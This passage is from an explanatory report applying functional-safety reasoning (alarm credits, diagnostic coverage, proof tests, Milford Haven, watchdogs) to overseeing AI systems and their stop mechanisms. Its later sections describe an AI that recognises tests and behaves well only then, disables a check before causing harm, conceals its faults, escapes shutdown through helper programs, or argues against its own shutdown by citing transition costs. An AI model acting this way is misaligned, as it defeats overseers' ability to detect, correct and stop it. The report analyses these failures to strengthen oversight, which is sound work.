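The operator also has to know what to do. Bridges and colleagues ask for a written guide to each response, covering the immediate action, how to decide whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. The plant has to train every operator who might be on duty, including those who cover for holidays and illness, and then test them with drills. An auditor should check the arrangements after a year and every five years after that.

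#### The tenfold limit

If the plant meets the conditions, the usual PFD for an operator's response is 0.1, a tenfold reduction in risk. Bridges and colleagues accept that figure without further calculation if the answer to all of these questions is no:

- Does the operator have less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act?
- Does the operator have to respond without explicit criteria and instructions?
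- Does the response involve several people?
- Does the operator get no feedback on whether the action worked?

The paper draws its conditions from guidelines that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published in 2001 and 2015. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, which presents a calculation tool, also equates one credit with a probability of 0.1 and does not cover claims of two credits. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, gives another reason for the limit, because it allows at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protection in the plant's ordinary control system, where most alarms appear.

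The 0.1 is therefore a convention that experts consider reasonable, and confirming it at a plant takes many drills. Operators who failed one time in ten would pass 29 drills in a row about 5% of the time, so a plant needs 29 drills without a failure to be 95% confident that its operators do better than 0.1. With 20 operators and one drill each per year, that takes about a year and a half. Showing a PFD below 0.01 with the same confidence would take 299 drills, or about 15 years. Operators are also likely to be more alert in a drill than on a quiet night, so the results probably overstate their reliability.

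#### The operator as part of the system

According to HSE's *Control systems*, an operator who must act as part of a safety function is part of the safety-related system. IEC 61508 also allows a person to form part of such a system but does not treat human factors in detail. HSE's guidance page *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* refers readers to a 2001 research report that proposed a framework for human factors in the standard. Kosmowski (2009) describes safety functions that the equipment and the operator carry out together, and the two combined must reach the required SIL.

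Suppose the tank's sensor and logic only raise an alarm, and the operator closes the valve. With a yearly test, hidden equipment failures still contribute 0.012 to the PFD, and the operator contributes 0.1. The total, 0.112, is slightly too high even for SIL 1. A flawless valve would lower it only to 0.103.

### What car makers expect of drivers

ISO 26262 credits drivers before the engineers design any safety mechanism, when they assign the ASIL. They put each hazard in a controllability class according to how many ordinary drivers, or other people on the road, could avoid the harm:

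| Class | Share of people able to avoid harm | ASIL if the injury could be fatal and the situation is common |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nearly everyone, without difficulty | None |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Under 90% | D |

A steering wheel that suddenly turns by itself at speed is usually rated C3. If tests showed that nine drivers in ten could hold the car in its lane, the rating would move to C2 and the limit on dangerous hardware failures would rise from 10 to 100 FIT. This gives the driver a tenfold credit, the same as an operator gets in a chemical plant. Moving from C2 to C1 loosens the coverage targets but leaves the limit at 100 FIT, which the standard only recommends at C1.

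Engineers can test a C2 claim with drivers in a realistic situation. ISO 26262 accepts 20 valid tests without a failure as adequate evidence, although they show with 95% confidence only that at least 85% of drivers would cope. Testing a C1 claim in the same way would take about 300 drivers, so engineers rely on expert judgement instead.

Drivers get this credit because they are already holding the wheel and can feel it move. ISO 26262 assumes that they are fit to drive, trained, and following the rules of the road. The argument would be weaker if the car steered itself while the driver read, because a driver who has to look up first has less time to react. The hazard could then move back to C3 without any change in the steering hardware.

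The standard also credits the driver, because it does not count a fault as latent if the driver perceives it. It is easy to overestimate how much the driver's awareness helps. Suppose the start-up test of the steering relay finds a welded relay and lights a warning lamp. The latent fault metric stays at 95% whatever the driver does. If the driver ignores the lamp for 500 hours of driving, the chance of a broken relay at the critical moment rises by nearly half, because the faults that the test finds last 500 hours instead of one.

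### The alarms at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to regain control of the plant while liquid hydrocarbons flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve had shut. The liquid overwhelmed the pipework leading to the flare, and about 20 tonnes escaped and formed a cloud that exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

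According to HSE's investigation report, two operators at Milford Haven had to recognise and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. A later guide to alarm systems from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association classes more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as definitely excessive. The rate at Milford Haven was about two and a half times that.

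The operators also had bad information. According to HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed the shut valve as open. No screen gave an overview of the process, which might have helped the operators see that more was flowing into the vessel than out. HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators could have stopped the unit at any point in those five hours, but they did not recognise that they needed to.

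An operator's credit of 0.1 assumes one clear alarm and at least 15 minutes to deal with it. Operators at Milford Haven had hours, but the alarm that mattered was one of hundreds and a key instrument was wrong. The credit would not have been justified there, and the failure that started the accident also caused the flood of alarms that hid it. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* considers alarm floods and nuisance alarms when judging how much protection an alarm gives.

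Nuisance alarms can do harm even when they are rare enough to handle. Suppose an alarm sounds falsely once a month and correctly once in ten years. Only one alarm in 121 is real, and an operator who dismissed them all without checking would be right more than 99% of the time. Bridges and colleagues count the ability to recognise false alarms as a main reason for using people, because it avoids needless shutdowns. This is an advantage only if the operator can check the alarm against another source of information. Without one, an operator who has learned to expect false alarms will probably dismiss the real one too.

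### Stops that nobody has to call for

Some protective devices stop the equipment unless they receive a sign that all is well, so nobody has to notice a fault. The EU regulation requires remote-controlled machines with wheels or tracks to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Such devices sometimes stop equipment that is working properly, for example when a radio link is lost.

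#### Trains

Trains have long used this principle in the dead-man's pedal, which applies the brakes if the driver's foot comes off it. In January 2003 a driver collapsed at the controls near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The weight of his legs kept the pedal down, and the pedal could not detect that he was unconscious. A guard elsewhere on the train had a working emergency brake but did not apply it. The train left the rails on a curve at about twice the speed limit, and seven people died, including the driver.

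A vigilance device is harder to defeat because the driver has to act. If the driver hasn't touched the controls for a set time, often about a minute, the device gives a warning and brakes the train unless the driver responds within a few seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a train covers 1.7 kilometres in that minute. Halving the interval would halve the distance but double the number of warnings.

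Those warnings cause needless stops. If a driver gets 360 warnings in a six-hour shift and misses one in 10,000 through distraction, the train brakes needlessly about once in 28 shifts, and a railway with 1,000 drivers on duty each day has 36 such stops. Devices that restart their timer whenever the driver moves a control give far fewer warnings. But a drowsy driver can learn to respond by habit, so a response shows that somebody is present, not that the driver is paying attention.

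#### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer does the same for software. It counts down, and a program that is running normally resets it at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer reaches zero and restarts the computer or switches the equipment to its safe state.

A simple watchdog timer detects only that a program has failed to reset it by a deadline, so the standards' tables list its diagnostic coverage as low, at 60%. Coverage rises to medium, at 90%, if the watchdog also reacts to a reset that comes too early. To reach 99%, engineers also have to check that the program runs its steps in the right order. A program that calculates the wrong answer on time can pass all of these checks. A badly designed program can also pass them if a small routine keeps resetting the timer after the main program has hung.

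The needless restarts come from healthy programs that occasionally run late. If a car's steering program runs 50 times a second and misses its deadline once in a billion cycles, it will restart about 1.7 times in the car's 9,500 hours of operation. A longer deadline would prevent most of these restarts, but it would also leave a hung program running longer, and the fault tolerant time interval limits how long that can be.

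#### Replacement at fixed intervals

Replacing a part on a schedule involves no fault detection. If technicians fit a new float sensor to the tank every year without testing the old one, the average PFD is 0.0044, the same as with a perfect yearly test. Replacement also removes faults that no test can reveal, which matters for parts such as the batteries of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer.

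At a dangerous failure rate of 1,000 FIT, technicians remove about 114 working sensors for each broken one, and each replacement may take the tank out of service. If technicians also fit one new sensor in a hundred wrongly and nobody checks, that adds 0.01 to the PFD, more than twice the 0.0044 from hidden failures. The schedule makes sense only if a new part is more likely to work than the one it replaces. Checking each new sensor after fitting therefore helps more here than replacing sensors more often, which would give technicians more chances to make the mistake.

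The same method works for software that deteriorates while it runs. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to power down their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. A counter in each generator's control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a fail-safe mode. If all four main units had started at the same time, the aircraft could lose all its alternating current, even in flight.

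The order didn't require anyone to check how close each aircraft was to the limit. Most of the power-downs would have interrupted units that were months away from it, but airlines could schedule the power-downs for when the aircraft was on the ground anyway. A continuously running plant has no such downtime, so the same precaution is far more disruptive there.

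## Design faults, software and machine learning

A counter in the Boeing 787's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, whatever the unit's age. No failure rate describes this fault, because the overflow depended on how long the unit had been running, not on chance. Each aircraft had four main units, but all four would have failed at the same time if they had been powered up together.

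This was a systematic failure, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), like IEC 61508, defines as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Diagnostic coverage and the latent fault metric apply to random hardware failures. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) places both under hardware design and explains that software needs a different approach because it doesn't fail randomly.

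### Faults without a failure rate

Since the standards can't set a limit on how often a design mistake occurs, they prescribe how engineers work. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods in the software part of ISO 26262, including coding guidelines, ways of checking a design, and measures of how much of the code the tests run. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL. They describe its underlying principle as the idea that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard does not focus on measuring the software's error rate.

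IEC 61508 grades protection against design mistakes by systematic capability (SC), from 1 to 4. The 2025 draft of the standard's software part ties the choice of techniques to the capability required. A SIL 2 trip normally needs both a low enough probability of failure and parts rated at least SC 2.

ISO 26262 makes an exception for software already proven in use. According to Schildbach, a car maker can skip the development process if field records show an incident rate below 1 FIT for ASIL D. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without an incident, which is the whole working life of some 315,000 cars. A popular model can accumulate that many hours, but the record counts only if the software hasn't changed.

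Two copies of the same program fail on the same input, so engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write different versions. Suppose each version fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail together on one demand in a million. If 5% of each version's failures came from mistakes both teams had made, both would fail together on about one in 20,000. Schildbach reports that independent teams are likely to make the same errors.

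Engineers also monitor software while it runs. The check on the steering motor's current can catch a wrong command caused by any programming mistake, provided the command leads to an implausible current. But the check's 90% coverage figure came from a table for hardware faults, so it is not an estimate of the share of programming mistakes the check would catch.

### The case against a coverage figure for AI

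These definitions support a strong argument, by inference, against assigning a diagnostic coverage to the overseers of an AI system. When such a system misbehaves, the chips have usually done every calculation correctly. The behaviour comes from the training data, the training method and the instructions, so in the standards' terms it is systematic, and every copy of the model shares it. A company that runs a million copies therefore cannot treat them as independent components, of which a predictable number will break this year.

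Coverage also needs a denominator, which is the total rate of dangerous failures. An engineer can list the ways a float sensor fails and estimate a rate for each. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system, so a claim that overseers detect 90% of its dangerous failures has no defined meaning in IEC 61508.

It can even be hard to decide what counts as a failure. Salay and Czarnecki point out that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is why engineers train a network on examples. The training set does not replace the specification, because it is always incomplete and may under-represent the rare cases that matter most. They estimated how many of ISO 26262's methods remain usable, giving more weight to those that the standard recommends more strongly:

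| | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| Specification exists, but people can't interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

So machine learning weakens the process requirements too, although they are the standards' main answer to faults that have no rate.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, take the opposite view. They argue that most machine learning is statistical model fitting, so its errors are random and engineers can calculate their probability. They conclude that engineers should reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous random failures for the AI's mistakes.

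Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement, which follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose, for illustration, that the two averages are ten units apart, each curve has a standard deviation of one unit, and the threshold is halfway between the averages. The classifier then misclassifies about one "left" object in 3.5 million. If the average for "left" objects is one unit closer to the threshold in real use than in training, their error rate rises to one in 32,000, 110 times higher.

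The proposal has merit because a fixed fault can have a real failure rate if the inputs that trigger it arrive at random, in a stable mix. Pedestrians crossing in front of a car may come close to that. The proposal's main weakness is that an error rate from one mix of inputs gives little information about another. Braband and Schäbe therefore require representative training data and similar operating conditions, and they call their example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. A general-purpose system that follows open-ended instructions from millions of people is much further from these conditions. ISO/IEC adds that if the system also keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

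### Credit only for what a check catches

The objection rules out copying a percentage from a hardware table into an argument about AI, but it does not remove the rule behind the percentage, that a safety mechanism gets no credit for the faults it misses. This is an inference from the engineering, and neither standard applies it to AI.

Applying the rule doesn't require a failure rate. A start-up test that passes every steering relay, welded or not, deserves no credit, whether relays fail at 25 or 2,500 FIT. Likewise, if overseers learn of an AI system's harmful actions only from its own activity log, their power to stop the system deserves no credit against harmful actions that don't appear in the log.

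The rule is stricter in one respect for systematic faults, because a check that misses a design fault will probably miss it every time and in every copy. The cautious assumption is that the check will never find that fault.

Without a number, engineers can't add up the risk and compare it with a target, so they can't conclude that a design is safe enough. They can still identify gaps, rank two designs that differ only in what they detect, and refuse credit until somebody supplies evidence.

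### What 299 trials can prove

Testers can estimate a check's coverage by planting faults and counting how many it catches. If the true coverage is c, the chance of catching all n independent planted faults is cⁿ. To claim coverage of at least 99% with 95% confidence, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so the check must catch at least 299 planted faults without a miss. The same calculation gave 299 drills for the plant operators.

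| Coverage claimed, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The first three rows are the levels that the standards' tables call low, medium and high. To pass reliably, a check needs to be much better than the claim. A check with a true coverage of 99.9% would still miss at least one of 299 planted faults about a quarter of the time, and the tester would then have to continue to 473 faults.

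The calculation requires the trials to be independent. Three hundred variations on ten basic faults provide much less evidence than 300 separate faults, because a check that catches one variation of a fault will probably catch the others.

The planted faults must also resemble the real ones. Suppose the check catches 99% of the kinds of fault the testers thought of and none of the other kinds, and a fifth of the real faults are of other kinds. Its true coverage is then about 79%. Running 3,000 trials instead of 299 would not reveal this, because the extra trials would include only the kinds of fault the testers thought of.

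Chip designers can systematically list possible faults, such as every gate connection stuck at 0 or at 1, though the list doesn't include every way a chip can break. For design mistakes and the behaviour of a trained model, testers have to imagine the faults, since a team that could list all the real ones would probably fix them.

### Software that almost never fails

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli made the same kind of calculation for software as a whole. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, they concluded that statistical testing can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because it would take far too long. Statistical models that predict how reliability grows as programmers remove bugs did not avoid the problem. Combining several separately written versions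 didn't either, because experiments can't confirm that the versions fail independently at the very low failure rates required.

The size of the problem depends on the target failure rate. In continuous operation, SIL 4 allows a dangerous failure rate of at most 10 FIT. According to Braband and Schäbe, a proven-in-use claim at that level requires 300 million failure-free hours, which would take a single machine 34,000 years.

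In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguished building reliable software from demonstrating that it is reliable. They argued that the reliability requirements for the most critical systems are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating the reliability is more often the obstacle than achieving it. A program could therefore be reliable enough without anyone being able to demonstrate it. In *The problems of assessing software reliability*, Littlewood (2000) described the levels of reliability that can be claimed on scientific grounds as relatively modest.

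Modest levels of reliability can still be useful. An overfill trip at SIL 2 needs a probability of failure on demand below 0.01, so 299 realistic simulated demands without a failure would support the claim for its software. SIL 4 would take 29,956. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the UK Ministry of Defence, concludes that such methods help to manage risk where they fit, but that standards are unlikely to require them because they don't suit all software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 "highly recommends" probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while another part of the series states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

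Supporting a claim that overseers detect 99% of an AI system's dangerous behaviour takes only 299 trials, which a laboratory could run. The assumption that the planted faults resemble real ones is the weaker part of the argument, and more trials don't strengthen it.

### How standards treat machine learning

A car's camera system can work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. Since nothing has malfunctioned, the event counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator of diagnostic coverage. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, known as "safety of the intended functionality". Salay and Czarnecki, writing while the standard was still in development, noted that it handled performance limits through hazard analysis and vehicle tests and set no requirements for developing the software.

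ISO/IEC observes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. A table in the second edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), the standard neither recommends the practice nor advises against it. Braband and Schäbe interpret the advice as applying to AI that reconfigures a control system after a fault, not to AI that performs the system's ordinary function.

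Several newer documents now deal with AI directly:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in cars without any malfunction | Standard, published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety and AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI in general | Technical report, published in January 2024; information only |
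| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements, guidance and examples to follow TR 5469 | Technical specification, in development |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Functional safety in general, with AI in its scope | Final vote closed on 13 November 2026; not yet published |

ISO's (2024) specification for road vehicles has a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. In February 2026, ISO's *New work items* (2026) listed a proposal for a separate part on definitions and concepts.

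TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions placed around equipment that AI controls. In the last arrangement, the usual calculations still apply to the protection, because a relay or a simple limit check has known failure modes even if the AI doesn't. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) draws on this report and a related ISO/IEC document on controllability, and concludes that critical infrastructure can accept more autonomous AI only if people can monitor it, interrupt it and take back control in time.

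TS 22440 is meant to turn the report's information into requirements. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. ISO/IEC registered the part containing the requirements as a project in May 2024. Voting on a committee draft of the part containing examples closed on 11 April 2026.

#### Three technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it meets functional safety standards. Class I technology can meet the existing standards. Class II can't meet them fully, but engineers can identify additional methods, such as extra testing, that give enough assurance. For class III, engineers can't identify a sufficient set of methods. The class depends on both the technology and its use, so a small, fixed network that estimates a temperature could be in a better class than a large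 one that drives a car.

The 2025 draft of IEC 61508's general requirements uses classes with the same numbers. Its scope covers class I directly and class II in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows the safety integrity level to apply to the hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. The scope of the draft software part is less clear, because it mentions classes II and III together and does not state this limit. The published edition may settle the difference.

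Under the note on hardware, a processor could reach SIL 3 by detecting nearly all its own faults and still run a class III network that gives a wrong answer, because the processor would be calculating that answer correctly. Today's large language models probably belong in class III when their use is open-ended, although the draft does not classify them. If so, a company could claim a SIL for the computer that runs the model and for a conventional shutdown circuit around it, but not for the model's behaviour.

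*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an AI agent's rate of unsafe actions, its use of confirmation steps and its interruptibility could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis. Measuring interruptibility is like testing the tank's valve, and even a perfect score would not show that anyone would notice when to interrupt the agent.

### Faults that happen on purpose

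Functional safety standards largely leave sabotage to other standards. According to IEC, the third edition requires engineers to consider malevolent action only in the hazard and risk analysis. Otherwise, the series refers to security standards such as IEC 62443. The 2025 draft does add that engineers who identify a reasonably foreseeable cyber threat need to take measures against it throughout the system's life.

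The division makes practical sense because functional safety calculations assume that nobody coordinates the faults. The tank's two float sensors together have a PFD of 0.00024 because both are rarely broken at once. That figure doesn't apply if somebody who wants the tank to overflow disables both on the same night, just after the technicians have left. A security engineer would instead ask how hard it is to reach the sensors.

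The draft scope does not address a component that itself acts with a purpose, such as an AI system working against its overseers. Such a system would be neither a broken part nor an unauthorised person breaking in. Engineers could treat its behaviour as a systematic fault, but the series has no adequate set of methods for a class III system. They could instead treat it as an attacker, but then most of the protection would have to come from security measures that assume the attacker is already inside.

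The standards do not cover this case, so what follows is an inference. A component that can recognise a test could behave well in all 299 trials and badly afterwards, so its measured coverage would be 99% or more and its real coverage zero. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. Engineers designed that behaviour deliberately, but the effect on the test results would be the same if training had produced it by accident.

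The timing rules fail as well. The rule that diagnostics should run 100 times as often as demands occur assumes that the fault and the demand are unrelated, but a component could disable a check and then immediately cause the situation the check was meant to handle. For the same reason, an engineer could no longer ignore combinations of three faults as too unlikely.

People disagree about whether present AI systems have purposes in this sense, and the shutdown experiments that Thorstad reviewed don't settle it. A cautious engineer can avoid the question by giving credit only to protection that the component can't influence, such as a limit in separate hardware or a check whose timing it can't predict. Under that rule, an AI system's reports about its own faults would still help find honest mistakes, but they would get no credit against a fault that also led the system to conceal it.

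## Counting the power to stop or correct an AI system

The overseers' power to stop or correct an AI system can lie beyond the system's influence if the stop works through hardware or access permissions that the system can't change. But the stop protects nobody until somebody uses it, and that takes a chain of steps like the one that closes the tank's valve:

| Step | Overfill trip | AI system | Example of a failure |
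|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Float sensor | Monitoring software, audits, staff, users | The monitor doesn't recognise the behaviour |
| Decide | Relay or small computer | Engineer on duty, manager, automatic rule | Nobody knows who may order a stop |
| Stop or correct | Inlet valve | Cutting access, shutdown, rollback, retraining | Copies keep running elsewhere |
| Reach a safe state | Isolated tank | Work handed over, effects contained | A service that people need goes down |

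This mapping is inferred from the engineering, but writers on AI oversight have arrived at similar lists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of catastrophic risk, says that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the authority and practical means to step in. Without these, the reviewer's approval is largely a formality.

The closest published work to a safety engineer's analysis of the chain is Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues' *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They studied a generic AI company whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own software, and reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. One of their methods, STPA, treats safety as a control problem (Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook). The analyst lists the commands each controller can give and asks how each could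 be unsafe.

One unsafe command on their list is a kill order that arrives after the agent has produced harmful outputs. The team traces this to two possible causes, neither of which involves a broken part. The overseers may see the need for the order but lose time in the company's decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches them.

Carlucci and colleagues don't use diagnostic coverage or latent faults. They set aside failure modes and effects analysis, the method the FMEDA spreadsheets are based on, because it lists how individual parts fail and is less suited to risks that arise from interactions between parts. They also point out that methods such as fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Both objections apply to the arithmetic that follows, which works best for an episode of misbehaviour with a clear beginning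 and a deadline.

### A product of four chances

Take an episode in which an AI system would do serious harm if nobody intervened. The chance that the overseers avert the harm is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(averted) = P(detected) × P(in time | detected) × P(acted on | detected in time) × P(stop works | acted on)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. "Stop works" includes reaching a safe state. Nobody has the failure rates needed to get these numbers for an AI system, so the figures below are illustrative.

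Suppose at first that detection always comes in time and that the overseers always act on it. Only detection and the stop itself can then fail:

| Detection | Stop works | Harm averted | Harm falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 9.9 |

If overseers detect 60% of episodes, making the stop a hundred times less likely to fail raises the share of harm averted from 54% to only 60%. Raising detection to 90% without changing the stop gives 81%. Detection limits the credit, because overseers can't avert an episode they never notice. A plant operator's usual tenfold credit corresponds to averting 90% of the harm, so no stop, however reliable, could justify that credit if overseers detect less than 90% of episodes.

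The reliability of the stop also limits how much harm detection can avert. If detection were perfect but the stop worked half the time, the overseers would avert half the harm. Improving the weaker of the two factors averts the most harm.

Testers will usually measure detection and the stop separately, and multiplying the two results assumes that the failures are unrelated. With detection at 0.6 and the stop at 0.9, multiplying gives 0.54 as the share averted. Related failures would change that only slightly in this example. The share could be as low as 0.5 if the stop fails only in episodes that somebody has noticed, or as high as 0.6 if it fails only in episodes that nobody noticed. It can't exceed 0.6, the detection rate, whether or not the failures are related.

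Overseers can raise the cap by adding a second means of detection. Two monitors that each catch 60% of episodes would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if they always missed the same ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours several layers of protection over a single very dependable technique, because no known technique guarantees enough safety, and it examines whether the techniques share failures. The beta factor accounts for the same problem in the tank's two sensors.

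#### Time and decision

In practice the two middle factors are below 1. If 80% of detections come in time and the overseers act on 90% of those, the share averted in the first row of the table falls from 0.54 to 0.39.

A review of the system's past actions contributes to this product only if the harm is still to come. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes such reviews from control that changes the system's output. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring of coding agents that examines sessions after they end, so a warning may arrive when the agent's code is already in use. Monitoring can do better if it delays risky actions as well as flagging them. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), suspicious behaviour can trigger both a delay and an alert to a person. The delay gives that person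 more time to decide, as a lower alarm level on the tank does for the operator.

The decision can fail because nobody has clear authority. Carlucci and colleagues found one named role in AI developers' public safety frameworks that could expand a deployment, but no named holder of the power to pause, restrict or reroute a system. They acknowledge that the companies may have such people without disclosing it.

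It can also fail because stopping has drawbacks. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposed framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, mentions harm to users, financial and reputational losses for the developer, and the risk that a cautious company falls behind a less cautious one. The people who decide may then wait for stronger evidence than the danger justifies.

An AI system could add to that reluctance without interfering with the switch. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a test case in which a user is considering shutting down or replacing an AI system. The bad response cites transition risks, sunk costs or the loss of institutional memory. The good response judges the decision on its merits, gives no weight to the AI's own continuity and offers to help with the transition. Some of the practical objections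 might be true, so a manager could find it hard to tell honest advice from an attempt to avoid shutdown. A system that resisted shutdown only by arguing in this way would pass every test of whether it obeys a stop command.

The four factors can also decline together. Carlucci and colleagues describe how, over months, staff might grant permission exceptions, delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, and review more and more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable by itself, but all respond to the same pressure for speed. If all four factors fall from 0.9 to 0.8, the share averted falls from 0.66 to 0.41.

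### Two failures that nobody sees

Overseers can fail to notice that the AI system is misbehaving or that their stop no longer works. ISO 26262 does not itself apply its distinction between residual and latent faults here, but misbehaviour that the monitoring misses is like a residual fault because it can do harm immediately, as can the 2.8 FIT of motor driver failures that the steering check doesn't catch. A stop that wouldn't work is like a latent fault, such as the welded relay, because it harms nobody until the system misbehaves.

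Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call a malfunctioning stop button a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to let the person influence the system. The unconnected emergency button at Buncefield was one. An AI system's stop mechanism could become one if somebody changes a password, moves the system to another cloud provider or lets it start helper programs that the shutdown script doesn't cover.

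Non-resistance removes one cause of such failures, the system's own opposition to being stopped. It doesn't repair a broken shutdown script, make misbehaviour easier to see, or help if the monitoring software has silently crashed. Such a crash is another latent fault, in the equivalent of the sensor.

Stop drills can find a broken stop, as proof tests do for the tank's trip. In a full drill, the overseers shut down a running system through the real controls, check that every copy and helper program has stopped, and time the whole sequence. Suppose that routine changes break the stop about once a year, at random moments, and that every drill reveals the fault and leads to an immediate repair. With detection at 0.6, the share of harm averted is:

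| Drills | Stop works | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Monthly | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Daily | 0.999 | 0.60 |

Monthly drills are clearly worth the trouble in this example. Daily drills add very little, because by then nearly all the remaining harm comes from episodes that nobody noticed.

A drill also has to leave the shutdown mechanism working. Technicians at Buncefield could disable the high-level switch by testing it, and an engineer who turns off automatic restarts for a drill could make a similar mistake.

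The harder problem is that overseers normally drill a system that is behaving well. Even 299 successful shutdowns in a row support a claim of 99% reliability only under the same conditions, which don't include a system with a reason to resist. The drills therefore give better evidence about passwords, scripts and staff than about the system's willingness to stop. They give good evidence about both only if the stop doesn't need the system's cooperation. Drill results also go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues warn that upgrading to a new model changes the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring stays calibrated to the old one, and the same is probably true of a stop procedure.

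### Reports from the system itself

Active support could raise the cap, because a system's reports of its own mistakes act as a self-test. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* makes the related argument that, for corrigibility to last over time, systems will need to seek out corrective interventions as a matter of policy, not only respond to them.

If the overseers detect 60% of episodes on their own and the system reports half of the rest, total detection rises to 80%. With a stop that works 90% of the time, the share of episodes averted rises from 54% to 72%. To get the same gain from monitoring alone, the overseers would have to halve the number of episodes they miss.

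Self-reporting helps when an agent makes an honest mistake and reports it, such as deleting the wrong file. A system that misunderstands its task would see nothing to report, and one that conceals its actions would not report them.

Relying on reports can also weaken the overseers' own checks. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. They add that careful reviewers do this too, so giving people more time wouldn't solve the problem.

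The average detection rate can mislead. Suppose 80% of episodes are honest mistakes and 20% involve concealment, and the overseers at first detect 60% of each kind. The system then starts reporting 90% of the honest mistakes they would otherwise miss, and the overseers, now trusting it more, detect only 40% of the concealed episodes. Overall detection rises from 60% to about 85%, while detection of concealed episodes falls by a third. If the concealed episodes are the most dangerous, the overseers may be less safe than before.

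One response is to keep the checks separate from the system. A telecom engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted one AI system to generate code and a different one to generate its guardrails, just as developers and testers should be different people. Any credit for detecting concealment would then depend on the independent checks.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

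The theoretical literature on corrigibility has a result that makes detection an explicit requirement. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. The chatbot first shapes the conversation. The person then either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the chatbot finally obeys or finds a way to continue, for example by opening a new chat window. The authors call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

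- Obedience: the system shuts down properly whenever the human asks, together with any other agents that it has created.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available, continuing is worse on average than stopping.
- Caution: shutting the system down is never harmful on average, compared with a neutral outcome that the authors set at zero.

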